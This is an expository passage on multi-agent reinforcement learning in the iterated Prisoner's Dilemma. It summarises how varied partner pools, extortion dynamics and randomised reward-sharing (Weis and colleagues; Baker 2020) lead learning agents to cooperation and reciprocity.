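In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its partner loses 1. Each episode has 100 rounds with the same partner. In half of its episodes, a learning agent plays another learner. In the other half, it plays a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, but its network has memory that lasts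 the whole episode.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another under both A2C, a standard algorithm, and PPI, a new one that chooses actions by predicting how the game will continue. Weis and colleagues then tried two variations of the training. In one, they told each agent at the start of an episode which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced a learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so learners met only each other. The agents ended up defecting in both variations.

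The labels destroyed cooperation, although recognising a partner normally helps reciprocity. They identify the kind of partner at the outset, so an agent can learn a separate policy for learners. That policy is never trained with the fixed strategies, so the agent is in much the same position as one that has only ever met learners.

### Adaptation, extortion and cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps and tested each one separately.

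**Agents learn to adapt.** An agent that may face any of thousands of strategies does best by working out its partner's strategy during the episode and then playing the best response to it. PPI agents trained only with the fixed strategies learned to do this within a single game.

**An adaptable agent can be extorted.** Suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and always defects after its partner defects. In this game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains an average of 2p in the next round. If p is 0.75, the partner does best to cooperate every time, although it averages only 0.5 points while the extortioner averages 1.25. To test whether agents would learn something similar, Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it.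 The new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unequal terms.

**Two extortioners push each other towards cooperation.** Each has a partner that returns 1.5 points for every point spent, so both can gain by cooperating more. If both followed the rule above and never changed, cooperation would die out, because each would sometimes fail to return it. When the researchers trained two extortioners together, each made the other more cooperative during the episode, and training then reinforced the change. PPI agents reached cooperation this way, while A2C agents moved towards it at first but in some runs later fell back into defection.

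In the full experiment, the three steps happen together. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, which gives other learners a reason to influence them instead of defecting.

### Between episodes and within them

The findings are compatible because agents that change partners between episodes can still play repeatedly with the same partner within an episode. In Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, randomly paired agents played only one round before changing partners, so they had no chance to retaliate against a defector. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, a defection in the first round could affect the next 99, even if the two agents never met again after the episode.

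| Training | Rounds with one partner | Mixed with fixed strategies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues, random pairing | 1 | No | Defection |
| Weis and colleagues, learners only | 100 | No | Defection |
| Weis and colleagues, partners labelled | 100 | Yes | Defection |
| Weis and colleagues, no labels | 100 | Yes | Cooperation |

Long episodes make retaliation possible, but they don't ensure that agents learn to use it. If every partner defects whatever an agent does, the agent gains nothing by responding to its partner, and learners that start by defecting can keep defecting. Partners with varied strategies give agents a reason to pay attention to what the other player does. Frozen partner pools have a similar effect in common-interest games, where agents have to find out which convention their partner follows.

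Weis and colleagues didn't test their mixed pool with one-round meetings, where it would be very unlikely to help without some form of reputation or partner choice. Because a partner can't retaliate in a later round, an agent always gains a point by defecting. A researcher who wants both varied partners and reciprocity in a Prisoner's Dilemma should therefore change partners between episodes and keep them together within each episode for long enough to reciprocate.

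### Randomising how much agents care about each other

Training can also create varied partners by changing what the learners want. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, randomised how much agents shared one another's rewards in each episode. For two agents, the reward used in training is

(1 − s) · own payoff + s · partner's payoff,

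where s is the weight on the partner's payoff. In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 2 points and gives its partner 4. Even in a single round, an agent therefore gains by cooperating if 4s is greater than 2(1 − s), or when s is above 1/3. Some draws make an agent friendly enough to cooperate unconditionally, while others leave it selfish.

Each agent receives a noisy reading of these weights, along with the noise level. One agent's reading may be much more accurate than the other's. An agent with a poor reading has to infer from its partner's behaviour whether the partner is friendly.

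After training, Baker tested the agents in the original game, with no reward sharing and no noise. Agents trained without the randomisation always defected. Those trained with it cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Uncertainty about the reward-sharing weights made this reciprocity more stable. Reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew the weights.

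Baker's method changes what an agent values for one episode and partly hides this from the other player, so it is closer to redrawing the agents' tastes in the orchard than to swapping their roles. Swapping roles in a Prisoner's Dilemma would make no difference, because both players have the same actions and payoffs. In the narrow passage, swapping ends changes which actions earn points, but each agent still cares only about its own points and can follow "East goes" without learning anything about its partner.

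Baker also tested for indirect reciprocity, where agents respond to how a partner has treated others. In groups of three, two agents played at a time while the third watched. In one test, an agent watched until the last round and then played a partner it had never met in that episode. It defected much more often against partners that had always defected than against partners that had always cooperated. In a harder test, an agent built up a history with one partner, watched that partner play a defector, and then played both. It favoured its earlier partner, but far from perfectly. Its choices improved when training included more games against past versions of the agents, which again made the partners more varied.
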